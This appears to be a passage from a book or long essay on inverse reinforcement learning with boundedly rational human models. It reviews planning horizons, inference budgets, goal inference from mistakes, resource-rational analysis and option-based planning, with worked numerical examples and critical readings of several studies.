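Few people treat everything they haven't thought through as worthless. Simon's chess players estimated the value of the position they expected to reach, and the three-step planner could do the same. Standing three steps from the reward is worth 4.58, or 3.34 after discounting. Subtracting her costs of 2.71 makes setting out worth 0.63, the same as for the woman who sees the whole way. If she values the position at only 3 before discounting, she stays. A short horizon does no harm when the estimate is good, so a short-sighted planner's mistakes depend on her estimates as much as on her horizon.

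Methods differ in what they assume about how planners value outcomes beyond their horizon. *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a receding horizon, in which the planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead from her current position and gives no value to anything further away. In the paper's experiments, a small horizon greatly reduced the computation needed for planning, and the method still handled new situations better than plain imitation.

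That assumption would fail for a driver crossing a city. If she looked ten road segments ahead and gave no value to the rest, she would have no reason to head towards her destination. The Google Maps study of 110 million trips, by Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, therefore keeps the destination in the calculation. The method first finds the best route to it from every road segment. It then works backwards for $H$ rounds, using

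$$v^{(h)}(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\,r(s,a)\,+\,v^{(h-1)}(s')}$$

where $v^{(0)}$ is the value of the best route and $s'$ is the segment that action $a$ leads to. Suppose two roads lead on from a junction, and the trip costs 5 by either. Counting only the best route, the junction is worth −5. After one round of the formula it is worth −4.31, because the formula takes both routes into account. The modelled driver thus weighs all the ways on, good and bad, for $H$ steps, and beyond that assumes she will take the best route. With $H = 1$ this is Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method. With no limit on $H$ it is a version of maximum entropy IRL, a widely used method in which the driver weighs every possible route all the way to the end.

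A horizon of ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may plan this way, considering every nearby path and approximating the rest, but their results support this idea only slightly. In nine test cities, the method reproduced 50.3% of driving routes exactly, against 50.1% for the next-best IRL method, and the study used a lenient significance threshold of $p < 0.122$. The form of the reward function mattered far more. With a simple linear reward, the same method reproduced only 45.5% of the routes.

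Some of that extra flexibility corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the false penalty. Anyone who read the learned rewards as preferences would wrongly conclude that drivers in Nottingham strongly prefer to go through that gate.

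### A different depth for each situation

The Google Maps model uses one horizon for every driver and every road. A person's foresight probably varies, since a pedestrian who has time to think ahead on an empty pavement may not have it when a car is approaching. Kim and colleagues built SC-AIRL (state-conditional adversarial IRL), a method in which planning depth can change from one moment to the next.

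Adversarial IRL trains two models against each other. One is a simulated planner that learns to maximise its reward. The other contains the reward function and learns to distinguish the planner's actions from the person's by raising the reward of actions the person takes more often and lowering the reward of actions the planner takes more often. The planner then adjusts to the new rewards, and the cycle repeats until its behaviour is hard to tell from the person's.

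The standard version trains a single planner that sums rewards over the whole future, with a discount factor of 0.99. SC-AIRL trains four planners for each participant, each with its own depth $h$. All four share one reward function, so any difference in their behaviour has to come from how they plan. Leaving out an extra weighting used in training, the planner with depth $h$ learns to value a course of action by

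$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \;+\; \gamma^h\, V^h(s_{t+h})$$

The sum covers the rewards inside the window. The last term is the *critic*, a learned estimate of all the rewards beyond the window. Each planner has its own critic.

Once the planners are trained, Kim and colleagues freeze them and fit a *router*. This is a small network that takes the current state and gives each depth a probability $p(h \mid s)$. The predicted chance of an action is then the average over the four planners:

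$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\, \pi^h(a \mid s)$$

The router learns these probabilities from the person's actions alone. In the pedestrian task, for instance, the planners that look 2 or 3 steps ahead wait 35–42% of the time when a car is close, while those that look 5 or 10 steps ahead wait 22–25% of the time. If a participant often waits near cars, the router gives more weight to the shallow planners in that situation, so the model treats the participant as looking less far ahead.

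The inferred depth therefore describes how a person behaves and doesn't measure how they think. It also depends on how accurate the critics are. Kim and colleagues show that with a perfect critic, depth would on average make no difference to what the planner learns, just as the three-step planner with an accurate estimate behaved like the woman who saw the whole way. Depth matters in their model because the critics learn from limited experience and make mistakes.

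### Crossing a road and overtaking on a motorway

The pedestrians were 52 people playing a game in which they had 30 seconds to steer a figure across several roads. They scored points for moving forward and for finishing early, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for a collision, depending on the colour of the car. Together they played 5,803 rounds. The drivers were 47 people from an earlier study who steered a car along a three-lane road among 35 other cars. Their score grew with the square of their speed, and 72% of their rounds ended in a crash. The four depths for drivers ran from 12 to 24 steps of 0.2 seconds each, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

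Kim and colleagues tested each model on maps and traffic scenarios that were not used to train it. They counted how often the participant took the action to which the model assigned the highest probability.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each round | 0.617 | 0.675 |
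| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying actions, with no reward or planning | 0.689 | 0.794 |

For pedestrians, about three-fifths of the improvement over the standard method comes from using a single short planning depth, and about a third from letting the depth vary with the situation. For drivers, the varying depth accounts for about half. Part of the improvement for drivers is unrelated to foresight, because SC-AIRL also drops an adjustable term that the standard method adds to its reward function. Dropping that term alone raises the standard method's score for drivers from 0.629 to 0.644.

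Despite these gains, SC-AIRL predicts both groups less well than a model that simply copies actions (last row). The drivers did nothing at 79.4% of the moments tested, so always guessing "nothing" would also have scored 0.794. Copying doesn't show what people would do in changed surroundings, but these scores alone give little reason to believe that SC-AIRL has captured how people drive.

Running the models in the pedestrian game gives better evidence. The participants got across in 52% of the test rounds. Simulated pedestrians from the standard method succeeded 27 percentage points more often and waited much less. Limiting the planner's foresight with SC-AIRL reduced the gap in success rate to 8 points. Pedestrians from the copying model succeeded 14 points less often than the participants.

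### The inferred preferences barely changed

If the standard method mistakes short-sightedness for preference, a method that allows for short-sightedness should infer different rewards. In the example of the two women, the standard method infers a reward of 3.7, but with the correct horizon the observer can't determine the reward from that distance. Kim and colleagues found a smaller difference. They compared the rewards that the two methods assigned to every action in the situations each participant had faced, and the average correlation was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers.

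Adversarial training gives somewhat different rewards each time it runs, so those figures should be compared with the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. The rewards from two runs of SC-AIRL correlated at about 0.80 for pedestrians and 0.87 for drivers, and those from two runs of the standard method at about 0.85 and 0.83. Switching methods therefore changed the rewards only a little more than repeating the training did. SC-AIRL's better predictions came mainly from its planners rather than from a change in the inferred preferences, so they are not evidence that the standard method had inferred anyone's preferences incorrectly.

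The agreement also doesn't show that either method inferred the participants' preferences correctly. Kim and colleagues treat the learned reward as a description of one participant in one game, and don't claim that it is the person's true reward. The experimenters also gave both methods the same extra rewards and penalties for how a round ended, so neither method had to infer from behaviour alone how much participants minded being hit by a car.

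The comparison does show that when people plan, the action they take most often can differ from the one they find most rewarding. Kim and colleagues sorted the pedestrian data into ten kinds of situation, according to whether the participant was on a road and how close the nearest car was. Both methods inferred that moving forward was more rewarding than standing still in all ten, yet in six of them participants stood still more often than they moved forward. Both models explain much of this waiting as a response to what might happen next, whereas treating each action as a direct sign of preference would suggest that participants liked standing still.

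### Why a short horizon can help when nobody is short-sighted

A model with a short horizon may predict people better because people look only a short way ahead. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) gives a statistical reason why it might do so even when they look further. An observer who assumes great foresight can explain almost any behaviour, since some distant reward will usually account for it. With only a few observations, the observer is likely to find a reward function that fits them but fails elsewhere. Assuming less foresight reduces this risk by limiting the range of behaviour that a reward function can explain.

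Xu and colleagues express this as a limit on how much value is lost by following the inferred policy instead of the expert's own. If the expert's discount factor is $\gamma_0$ and the observer uses a smaller one, $\hat\gamma$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

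Here $N$ is the number of observed actions, $|S|$ the number of states, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ the number of policies that could be optimal under $\hat\gamma$. The first term is the error from having little data, which grows with $\hat\gamma$ and shrinks with more observations. The second is the error from using the wrong discount factor, which disappears when $\hat\gamma = \gamma_0$. The best $\hat\gamma$ may therefore be lower than the true value, $\gamma_0$.

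The formula is too loose for us to tell where. With a true discount factor of 0.99, no policy can lose more than $100R_{\max}$, and at $\hat\gamma = 0.9$ the second term alone allows a loss of $90R_{\max}$. The proof also counts possible policies as though the observer already knew which action gives the highest immediate reward in each state. An observer who can choose those rewards freely can fit any behaviour without assuming any foresight, as Rawat and Rust's trick with logarithms shows.

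The experiments are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues simulated experts with a discount factor of 0.99 in four kinds of grid world and gave two IRL algorithms varying amounts of data. In every case, the discount factor that best reproduced the expert's actions was below 0.99. This best factor did not vary with the amount of data as simply as the theory suggests. It was high when data were very scarce, fell sharply as the data increased, and then rose again. With almost no data, long-range planning helped because it let the algorithm extend the few observed actions to nearby states.

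In practice an observer doesn't know the best discount factor, so Xu and colleagues choose it by cross-validation. They set aside a fifth of the observed actions, learn a reward function from the rest under each of 20 factors, and keep the factor whose reward function best predicts the actions set aside. This worked nearly as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and better than using the expert's true discount factor. But they measured success by how many actions the inferred policy got right, which doesn't show that a shorter horizon brings the inferred rewards closer to the true ones.

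A horizon chosen because it predicts behaviour well may therefore reflect the size of the dataset more than how far ahead people look. Scarce data can hardly explain the ten-step horizon in Google Maps, which came from an enormous dataset. But scarce data could explain part of the result for pedestrians and drivers, because Kim and colleagues train a separate model for each participant on a few thousand moments of play.

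### Anxiety and impulsivity

Comparing the inferred depth with a measure taken outside the game is one way to check whether the depth reflects something about people. The pedestrians filled in an anxiety questionnaire, and both groups answered questions about motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking.

Kim and colleagues expected anxiety to correlate with how much a pedestrian's planning depth varied between situations. More anxious participants did show less variation, with a correlation of −0.295 ($p = 0.033$). After adjusting for game score, the correlation shrank to −0.225 and was no longer statistically significant. It also depended on how long the router trained, falling to −0.13 in size with half as much training and rising to −0.35 with ten times as much. Kim and colleagues also simulated participants whose mix of depths was the same in every situation, and the recovered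 measure of variation still correlated with anxiety at −0.24. The link may therefore come from which depths people used overall rather than from how they adapted to their surroundings.

Impulsivity was compared with how much a participant's inferred depth changed when another vehicle was near. Inferred depth generally fell for pedestrians near cars and rose for drivers, and the more impulsive participants in both groups tended to show a larger change in their group's usual direction. Among drivers the correlation was 0.29 ($p = 0.048$), or 0.42 after adjusting for scores ($p = 0.003$). Among pedestrians it was −0.175 and not significant, with or without the adjustment. Even the result for drivers is shaky, because each driver's measured change varied a great deal between training runs, which had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.28 with one another.

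Someone who plans equally far ahead everywhere but chooses more erratically near cars could produce the same pattern, so some of the shift may not reflect a change in foresight. Kim and colleagues propose testing this more directly by putting the same person under time pressure and seeing whether the inferred planning depth falls.

### People who want the same thing but look different distances ahead

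Kim and colleagues learn a separate reward function for each person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that everyone has the same reward function and differs only in their discount factor. Its example is an intensive care unit, where some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. On this account, the doctors all have the same aims, but those who act sooner give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

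Differences in foresight can then help the observer. At the gym in the previous section, a member's choices revealed only the reward for exercising plus half the later benefit, a total of −1. Suppose a second member has the same rewards but gives the later benefit a weight of 0.9, so that her choices reveal a total of −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11. An observer who knows both weights can attribute the difference of 12 to 0.4 times the benefit, so the benefit is 30 and the reward for exercising is −16. Earlier work cited by Yao and colleagues proves a general version for people whose choices are noisy. Under suitable conditions, two known discount factors are enough to determine the shared reward function up to a constant.

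Usually the observer doesn't know the weights. If he wrongly gives the second member a weight of 0.7, he infers a benefit of 60 and a reward for exercising of −31, which fit both members perfectly but are badly wrong. A third member might expose the mistake. If her true weight is 0.7, her choices reveal a value of 5. But if the observer assumes her weight is 0.65, he predicts 8, and no reward function will fit all three members. Yao and colleagues prove that in their setting, given a wrong set of discount factors, either no reward function reproduces everyone's behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true one.

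In this small example, the observer could still keep his wrong answer by lowering the third weight to 0.6. That is harder in larger problems. Yao and colleagues report that with more than two people, a reward function that fits usually exists for only a small set of discount factors. They therefore search for the discount factors and the reward function together. The search needs care because a simple extension of Ng and Russell's method can give the same discount factor to people who behave differently.

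All of this depends on the assumption that people want the same thing. A doctor who takes patients off ventilators early may be giving less weight to what happens later, or she may worry more than her colleagues about the infections ventilators can cause. A method that gives every doctor the same reward function has to treat her worry as short-sightedness.

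## Maze walkers and chess players with limited time to think

Even within a person's planning horizon, some plans are much harder to find than others. A chess player may spot one forced win at once and miss another of the same length because it begins with a queen sacrifice. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that the Boltzmann choice rule can't represent this difference, because it ignores how hard the better action is to find.

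Two mazes, each containing a blue star and an orange star, illustrate the problem. In the first maze, the walker goes to the orange star. In the second, the best route to the orange star requires no more walking than before, but it is harder to find, and he goes to the blue star instead.

Suppose he makes ten trips through each maze and reaches the orange star nine times in the first and once in the second. The Boltzmann rule has to give the orange star the same probability in both mazes, and the best fit is 50%, so the observer concludes that the walker has no preference. If the observer instead assumes that the walker can examine only a few positions before moving, the observer can infer from the first maze that he prefers the orange star and from the second how well he can search. An assistant who understood this could tell him which way to turn at the start.

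### Inferring the budget

Jacob and colleagues treat a person's inference budget, the amount of computation she spends before choosing, as something for the observer to infer. They call this a latent inference budget model, "latent" because the observer can't see the budget directly. At each decision, person $i$ draws a budget $b$ from her own distribution $p_i(b)$, searches until the budget runs out, and acts on what she has found. The probability of an action is then an average over budgets:

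$$P_i(a \mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\, \pi_b(a \mid s; R)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the policy of someone with reward function $R$ who stops searching at budget $b$. The observer looks for the reward function and budget distributions that together make the observed actions most probable. Kim and colleagues average over planning depths in a similar way, but their weights depend on the situation, whereas the weights here depend on the person or group.

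Testing many budgets could take a lot of computation if each one needed its own search. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and still give a usable answer. Each stage must build on the previous one with a small, fixed amount of extra work. For example, a maze search can look at every position one step away, then extend those paths to two steps, then to three. Predicting the move of a walker with a budget of 20 involves the first 19 stages anyway, so an observer who notes the best move at each stage gets predictions for all 20 budgets from 20 stages of search, instead of the 210 that separate searches would take.

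### Simulated walkers

The maze test used five simulated walkers with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Each maze had five exits with different rewards. A walker searched as far as his budget allowed, then estimated the value of the positions he had reached with a rule of thumb that combined the reward of each exit with its distance, ignoring walls. He chose his next move by applying the Boltzmann rule to these estimates, which could be badly wrong. Since the budget counts steps, it sets a planning horizon, and the walker uses the rule of thumb to estimate the value of what lies beyond it.

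The budget model correctly predicted 44% of the walkers' moves in new situations. The Boltzmann model predicted 20%, and a model with the budget fixed at 20 for every walker predicted 16%. Beating these two models is a weak test, because both did worse than random guessing among four directions, which would be right 25% of the time.

The inferred budgets are better evidence for the method. They matched the true budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model inferred about the same amount of noise for the walker who looked one step ahead as for the one who looked 20. Jacob and colleagues attribute the budget model's remaining mistakes entirely to errors in its inferred rewards. Some of those mistakes must come from the randomness in the walkers' choices, but if the explanation is even partly right, the method learned the walkers' limits better than what they wanted. The conditions were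 ideal, because the same human model that the observer assumed also generated the data.

### Chess moves and colour names

For chess, Jacob and colleagues modelled players as using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, estimates how good each new position is, and revises the estimates for the moves that lead to it. The budget is the number of positions the player examines. A neural network learned from about 6 million moves on the website Lichess to evaluate positions and predict a player's first instinct in each. The researchers then fitted budgets to 50,000 moves by players at three skill levels and tested the predictions on another 12,040. The rival model varied how far players trust their first instinct over the results of their search.

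The other human test used a game in which two people see the same three colours. The speaker knows which one is the target and describes it, and the listener has to pick it out. A speaker who would normally call the target purple might call it blue if another colour is a more obvious purple. This requires her to consider how a listener would understand each word. The budget is the number of iterations of this reasoning, and at zero she simply uses a word that fits. The models had to identify the target from her description, using data from 46,994 rounds of the game.

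| Test | Inferred budget | Rival model | One budget for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | 44% | 20% | 16% |
| Chess, grouped by the player's rating | 44.17% | 43.77% | 43.64% |
| Colours, grouped by the pair's skill | 84.0% | 83.9% | 83.0% |
| Colours, grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% | 83.0% |

With real people, the budget model loses the large advantage it had in the mazes. In chess, it correctly predicts only about 48 more of the 12,040 test moves than the rival model. Most of its improvement over copying players' moves, which scored 42.06%, comes from including any search at all. In the colour game, it barely beats the Boltzmann model when the researchers group players by skill, and loses to it when they group rounds by difficulty. A model with no reasoning about the listener already scored 83.3% in this game, which left little room for improvement.

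The inferred budgets vary sensibly. In chess, where games ranged from under 30 seconds to over 25 minutes, they were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and in slower games. The method did not force the budgets into that order. The opponent's effect may partly reflect the player's own strength, since chess sites usually pair people of similar ability. In the colour game, the weakest pairs appeared to use words literally, while the stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener. Skill there meant a pair's success rate in the same game, so it is a less independent check than a chess rating.

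The results could be compared with true budgets only for the simulated walkers, because nobody knows how many positions a chess player examined before moving. The chess model also assumes that every player wants to win, so the test can't show whether allowing for a budget improves what an observer infers about preferences. Russell's machine, for example, might conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose, and the test doesn't show whether a budget model would help it avoid that mistake.

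### Goals behind failed plans

Someone who stops thinking too early may end up halfway through a plan that can't work. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built a method that infers a person's goal from such failures. They model a person who plans a few steps, carries them out, and plans again only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

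Each time she plans, she draws a random budget, which is the number of positions she will examine. Moderate budgets are the most likely, because very short plans are useless and very long ones are costly. She tends to explore positions that look promising, examining a position next with probability proportional to

$$e^{-(c+d)/\gamma}$$

where $c$ is the cost of getting there, $d$ is her estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and $\gamma$ sets how random the search is. When the budget runs out, she heads for the last position she examined. This puts the randomness in her search for a plan, whereas the Boltzmann rule puts it in her choice of each action.

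Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on puzzles in which a player tries to reach one of three gems. Locked doors block some routes, and each key opens only one door. The player's estimate of distance ignores doors, so she may head straight for a gem without the keys she needs. In one case she should have collected two more keys first, but she uses her only key on the first of two doors and can no longer reach the gem.

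Suppose the gems are red, blue and yellow, the observer starts out thinking the player is equally likely to want each, and the player has just shut herself off from the red one. A perfect planner who wanted the red gem would never do this, and a Boltzmann planner would do it rarely, say 2% of the time. If someone who wanted either of the other gems would do it 5% of the time, the observer's probability that she wants the red gem falls from 33% to 17%. But a player who often overlooks the second door might open the first one half the time when she wants the red gem. If the observer models her this way and the other figures stay the same, opening the first door raises the probability from 33% to 83%.

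*Sequential inverse plan search* is a method for drawing such inferences. The observer holds many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each move, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it, discards those that predicted poorly, and can bring back a discarded goal that has become plausible again. When a guessed plan runs out, the observer extends it with the same kind of limited search that the player uses, so the observer never has to work out in advance the best way to reach every gem from every position. In the gem puzzles, this cut the initial computation from 55 minutes to about three seconds.

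In a pilot study, eight people watched ten routes, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the player wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and 0.51 with a Boltzmann model's. On one route, the player turned back to fetch a second key, which led people to abandon their earlier guess. The Boltzmann model still largely favoured that gem, because it could treat the turn back as a random slip that the player could easily undo.

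The simulated players had known goals, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could also check whether the inferences were correct. Three quarters of the way through a route, their new method ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. The Boltzmann method scored 33%, no better than chance, because the puzzle was too large for it to solve with the computation allowed. A version of the Boltzmann method that was given in advance the positions the players would visit scored 80%, although at the halfway point it scored 60% and the new method 74%. In a taxi problem small enough to solve completely, the ordinary Boltzmann method scored 92% and the new method 67%. Much of the new method's advantage therefore comes from needing less computation, and less of it from modelling people more realistically. Still, the new method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time when five real people played the gem puzzles.

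### Slips, misspellings and bad plans

Some mistakes come from accidental actions or temporary confusion about the goal rather than poor planning, and *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to cover them. The paper gives the example of a man who leaves home without his keys. If he turns back after one step, an observer might think he started walking too soon by accident. If he gets as far as the bus stop before turning back, it looks more like he left the keys out of his plan.

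In the second experiment, a player stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and she can be confused about the goal itself. In one trial she spells "paer". People watching recognised this as a failed attempt at "pear", and the full model also inferred "pear". The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, because that word takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across 16 sequences in each experiment, the full model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the gem puzzles (18 people) and 0.86 in the word task (27 people). These were the highest overall correlations, but the simpler models sometimes did slightly better. For accidental actions in the gem puzzles, models that included only random slips fitted people's judgements best. The Boltzmann model also did well on bad plans in the word task, probably because the player could reverse them in one or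 two moves; modelling planning in more detail helps most when a mistake is large or permanent.

Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to best fit the same judgements they used to compare the models. This favours models with more settings to adjust, although the full model still outperformed the others under most of the settings they tried. They also designed the mistakes themselves, so the experiments show how people interpret certain errors but provide little evidence about how often people make them. Both studies gave the observer a short list of possible goals, each of which the player wanted for its own sake. Outside a puzzle, an observer would have to work out the possible goals, and whether a person wants a key for its own sake or for what it opens.

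### The cost of thinking

So far, the observer has simply chosen whatever budgets best fit the behaviour. *Resource-rational analysis* tries to predict them by assuming that people use their limited time and mental resources well. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best way of deciding as the method $m$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\text{utility of the result} \mid m\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\text{cost of thinking} \mid m\,]$$

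The penalty for thinking includes what a person could have done with the same time and attention. People needn't solve this equation themselves, as in Ortega and Braun's account. Lieder and Griffiths think people already have rules, acquired through evolution and learning, that roughly solve it.

Suppose looking one, two, three or four steps ahead gives a player an expected reward of 5, 7, 8 or 8.5. The best depth depends on what each step of thought costs her:

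| Steps ahead | Expected reward | After a cost of 0.8 per step | After a cost of 1.5 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 5.4 | **4.0** |
| 3 | 8.0 | **5.6** | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 |

If the penalty for looking ahead is 0.8, she should look three steps ahead. If a faster clock raises it to 1.5, she should look only two. Jacob and colleagues inferred smaller budgets in faster chess games, which fits this pattern.

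But the theory can easily explain too much. If the observer can set the cost after seeing how far ahead the player looked, every depth in the table counts as a sensible use of her time. A cost above 2 makes one step the best choice, and a cost below 0.5 makes four steps the best. In *The importance of constraints on constraints*, Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020) object that the approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint", so the limits proposed in different areas of psychology often have nothing in common.

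Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers must base the limits they assume on evidence or test them. In the example, a player who looks three steps ahead must have a thinking cost between 0.5 and 1. Researchers can use that range to predict what she will do in other tasks where her thinking cost is the same, and those predictions could be wrong. But Lieder and Griffiths concede that identifying people's limits is a critical bottleneck. Poor performance could come from a limit, a bad strategy or both, and they separate the two by assuming that people use the best strategy available within their limits.

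Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, accepts that this assumption is unfalsifiable if "constraint" is defined broadly enough. His list of constraints includes taking too few mental samples despite having resources for more, which most people would call a mistake. He argues that claims about particular constraints remain testable, and that researchers should start by assuming as few constraints as possible. If they wrongly assume that someone's memory has no relevant limit, her failure to recall a long list of words can reveal the error, whereas success with any one list can't rule out a limit because she might still fail with a longer one.

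This is a good reason to prefer simple models when the researcher knows what the person is trying to do. Fleig-Goldstein defines a constraint as something that makes a person do worse at a given task. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer doesn't know what the person is trying to do. When the maze walker goes to the blue star, he may have failed to find the orange one, or he may like blue. An observer who starts with the fewest constraints would assume he likes blue, which is the error that budget models are meant to prevent.

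### Tasks that reveal a person's limits

An experimenter can get around this problem by measuring a person's limits in a task where the rewards are known. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, ask which tasks would reveal the most about those limits. They use Mouselab, a game played on a tree of hidden rewards, each worth −4, −2, 2 or 4 points. The player can give up a point to uncover a reward, and can do this as often as she likes. When she is ready, she follows one path from the root to the tip of a branch and collects the rewards along it. Her clicks show which rewards she thought worth checking, so they give more evidence of how she plans than the final path alone.

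Dubey and colleagues simulated players who planned one, two or three steps ahead and could remember only the last few rewards they had uncovered. For each tree, they calculated how much a player's behaviour would, on average, reduce the observer's uncertainty about her limits. In a tree two levels deep, players with different horizons behaved alike, so the observer identified the horizon correctly only a third of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 60% with three levels and 72% with six.

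No tree was best by every measure. When the observer had to infer both horizon and memory, a tree with five levels gave the most information about five of the six types of player. But deeper trees require more clicks, and for four of the six types a tree with three levels gave the most information per click. The shallowest tree gave no information about any player. Dubey and colleagues report that it identified players with the shortest horizon and smaller memory every time, but its overall accuracy was one in six, which is what an observer would score by giving that same answer for everyone. The result therefore doesn't support their suggestion that small trees can be enough for simple planners.

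The researchers also trained a neural network to rank the trees quickly. The network chose the best tree, but so did simply picking the largest one, because they compared only a few simple designs. They have not yet tried the method on people. If it works, an experimenter could measure a person's planning horizon in Mouselab and use it to interpret that person's choices elsewhere. This would only work if the person looked equally far ahead in both settings, whereas Kim and colleagues assume that foresight can change from one moment to the next.

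## Taxi drivers and Wikipedia players who plan in larger steps

Looking further ahead takes more thought, so people often plan in larger steps. Someone crossing a city compares walking, driving and taking the train, rather than every sequence of turns that would get her there. Writing the introduction was one such step in Russell's plan for his essay. An observer sees only the turns or the keystrokes, so he has to infer the larger steps along with the person's preferences.

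### Choosing among options

Researchers in reinforcement learning call these larger steps options. An option has three parts: the states where a person can start it, the policy she follows while it lasts, and the probability that it ends in each state she reaches. For example, the option "take the train to work" can start at the station near her home. Its policy is to board the train and change at the right stop, and it ends when she reaches the office. A single action counts as an option that ends after one step.

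In Cundy and Filan's human model, a person has a set of options, $\omega$, which includes all the single actions. Whenever one option ends, she chooses the next by the Boltzmann rule, applied to options instead of single actions. The value of an option is the reward she expects while it lasts, plus the value of the state where it ends. Cundy and Filan assume that she allows for her own future slips when she calculates these values. If she plans a route turn by turn, she can slip at every junction, but once she has started an option, she makes few mistakes or none, as with a well-practised skill. A familiar option can therefore be worth more to her than a shorter route.

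### The road past the workplace

Cundy and Filan give the example of a taxi driver whose workplace is next to a landmark. She knows the way to work, so she finds it easiest to reach the landmark by driving to work first and then going one square west.

Some invented numbers show what an observer would make of this. Suppose the direct road has six junctions and the road past her workplace has eight. Each move costs 1, and a wrong turn wastes two moves, one out and one back. With $\beta = 0.4$ she takes the right turn 75% of the time, so getting past a junction costs her 1.68 moves on average. The option "go to work" takes her past the first seven junctions on the longer road without a mistake. If she chooses once, at the start, she has three ways to go:

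| Way to the landmark | Moves without mistakes | Expected moves | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct road, turn by turn | 6 | 10.1 | 33% |
| Past the workplace, turn by turn | 8 | 13.5 | 9% |
| "Go to work", then one more turn | 8 | 8.7 | 58% |

She passes her workplace on 67% of her trips. An observer with a flat model, which assumes she chooses every turn separately, would expect only 21%. To explain the difference, he has to conclude that she likes that road, and he fits a bonus worth 5.1 moves. A navigation app built on this estimate would keep sending her past her workplace, even though she would prefer the direct road with an app to guide her. She avoids the direct road only when she has to find the way herself.

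### Adding up the hidden sequences

An observer who knows about options still can't see which ones she used. If she drives past her workplace, she may have started "go to work" at the beginning, or halfway there, or never. Cundy and Filan therefore add up the probabilities of every sequence of options that could have produced the path:

$$P(\text{path} \mid R, \omega) = \sum_i P(\text{path} \mid \mathbf{o}_i) \prod_k P(o_{ik} \mid s_{ik}, R)$$

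Each $\mathbf{o}_i$ is one possible sequence of options $o_{i1}$, $o_{i2}$ and so on, and $s_{ik}$ is the state where she started the $k$-th option. The product is the probability that she would choose those options if her reward function were $R$. The factor before it is the probability that following them would produce exactly the observed path, which is 1 if the options are fixed routes that together make up that path. The observer calculates the sum for each candidate reward function and then applies Bayes' theorem.

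To find the sequences, the observer goes through the path one state at a time, beginning with an empty sequence at the first state. At each state, he finds every option that could start there and would produce the moves he saw next. He adds that option to every sequence that reaches the current state and records each extended sequence under the state where the option ends. When he gets to the end of the path, he has a complete list of the sequences.

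Take a short path with three moves to the workplace and a fourth to the landmark. Suppose that at each square on the way to work, the driver starts "go to work" with probability 0.4 and makes the next move on its own with probability 0.2. At the workplace, she turns west with probability 0.5. Four sequences fit the path:

| Sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Go to work", turn west | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.200 |
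| One single move, "go to work", turn west | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.040 |
| Two single moves, "go to work", turn west | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.008 |
| Four single moves | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.004 |
| **Total** | **0.252** |

The list grows quickly because she could have started each option in several places, and these possibilities multiply. Cundy and Filan put the number of sequences at $n^m$ when $m$ destinations each have an option leading to them from $n$ states. With $n = 5$, three destinations give 125 sequences and ten give nearly 10 million. If people can pick any state as a destination, the number grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Cundy and Filan consider dropping unlikely sequences while building the list, but warn that this is safe only if the observer is very confident in the human model.

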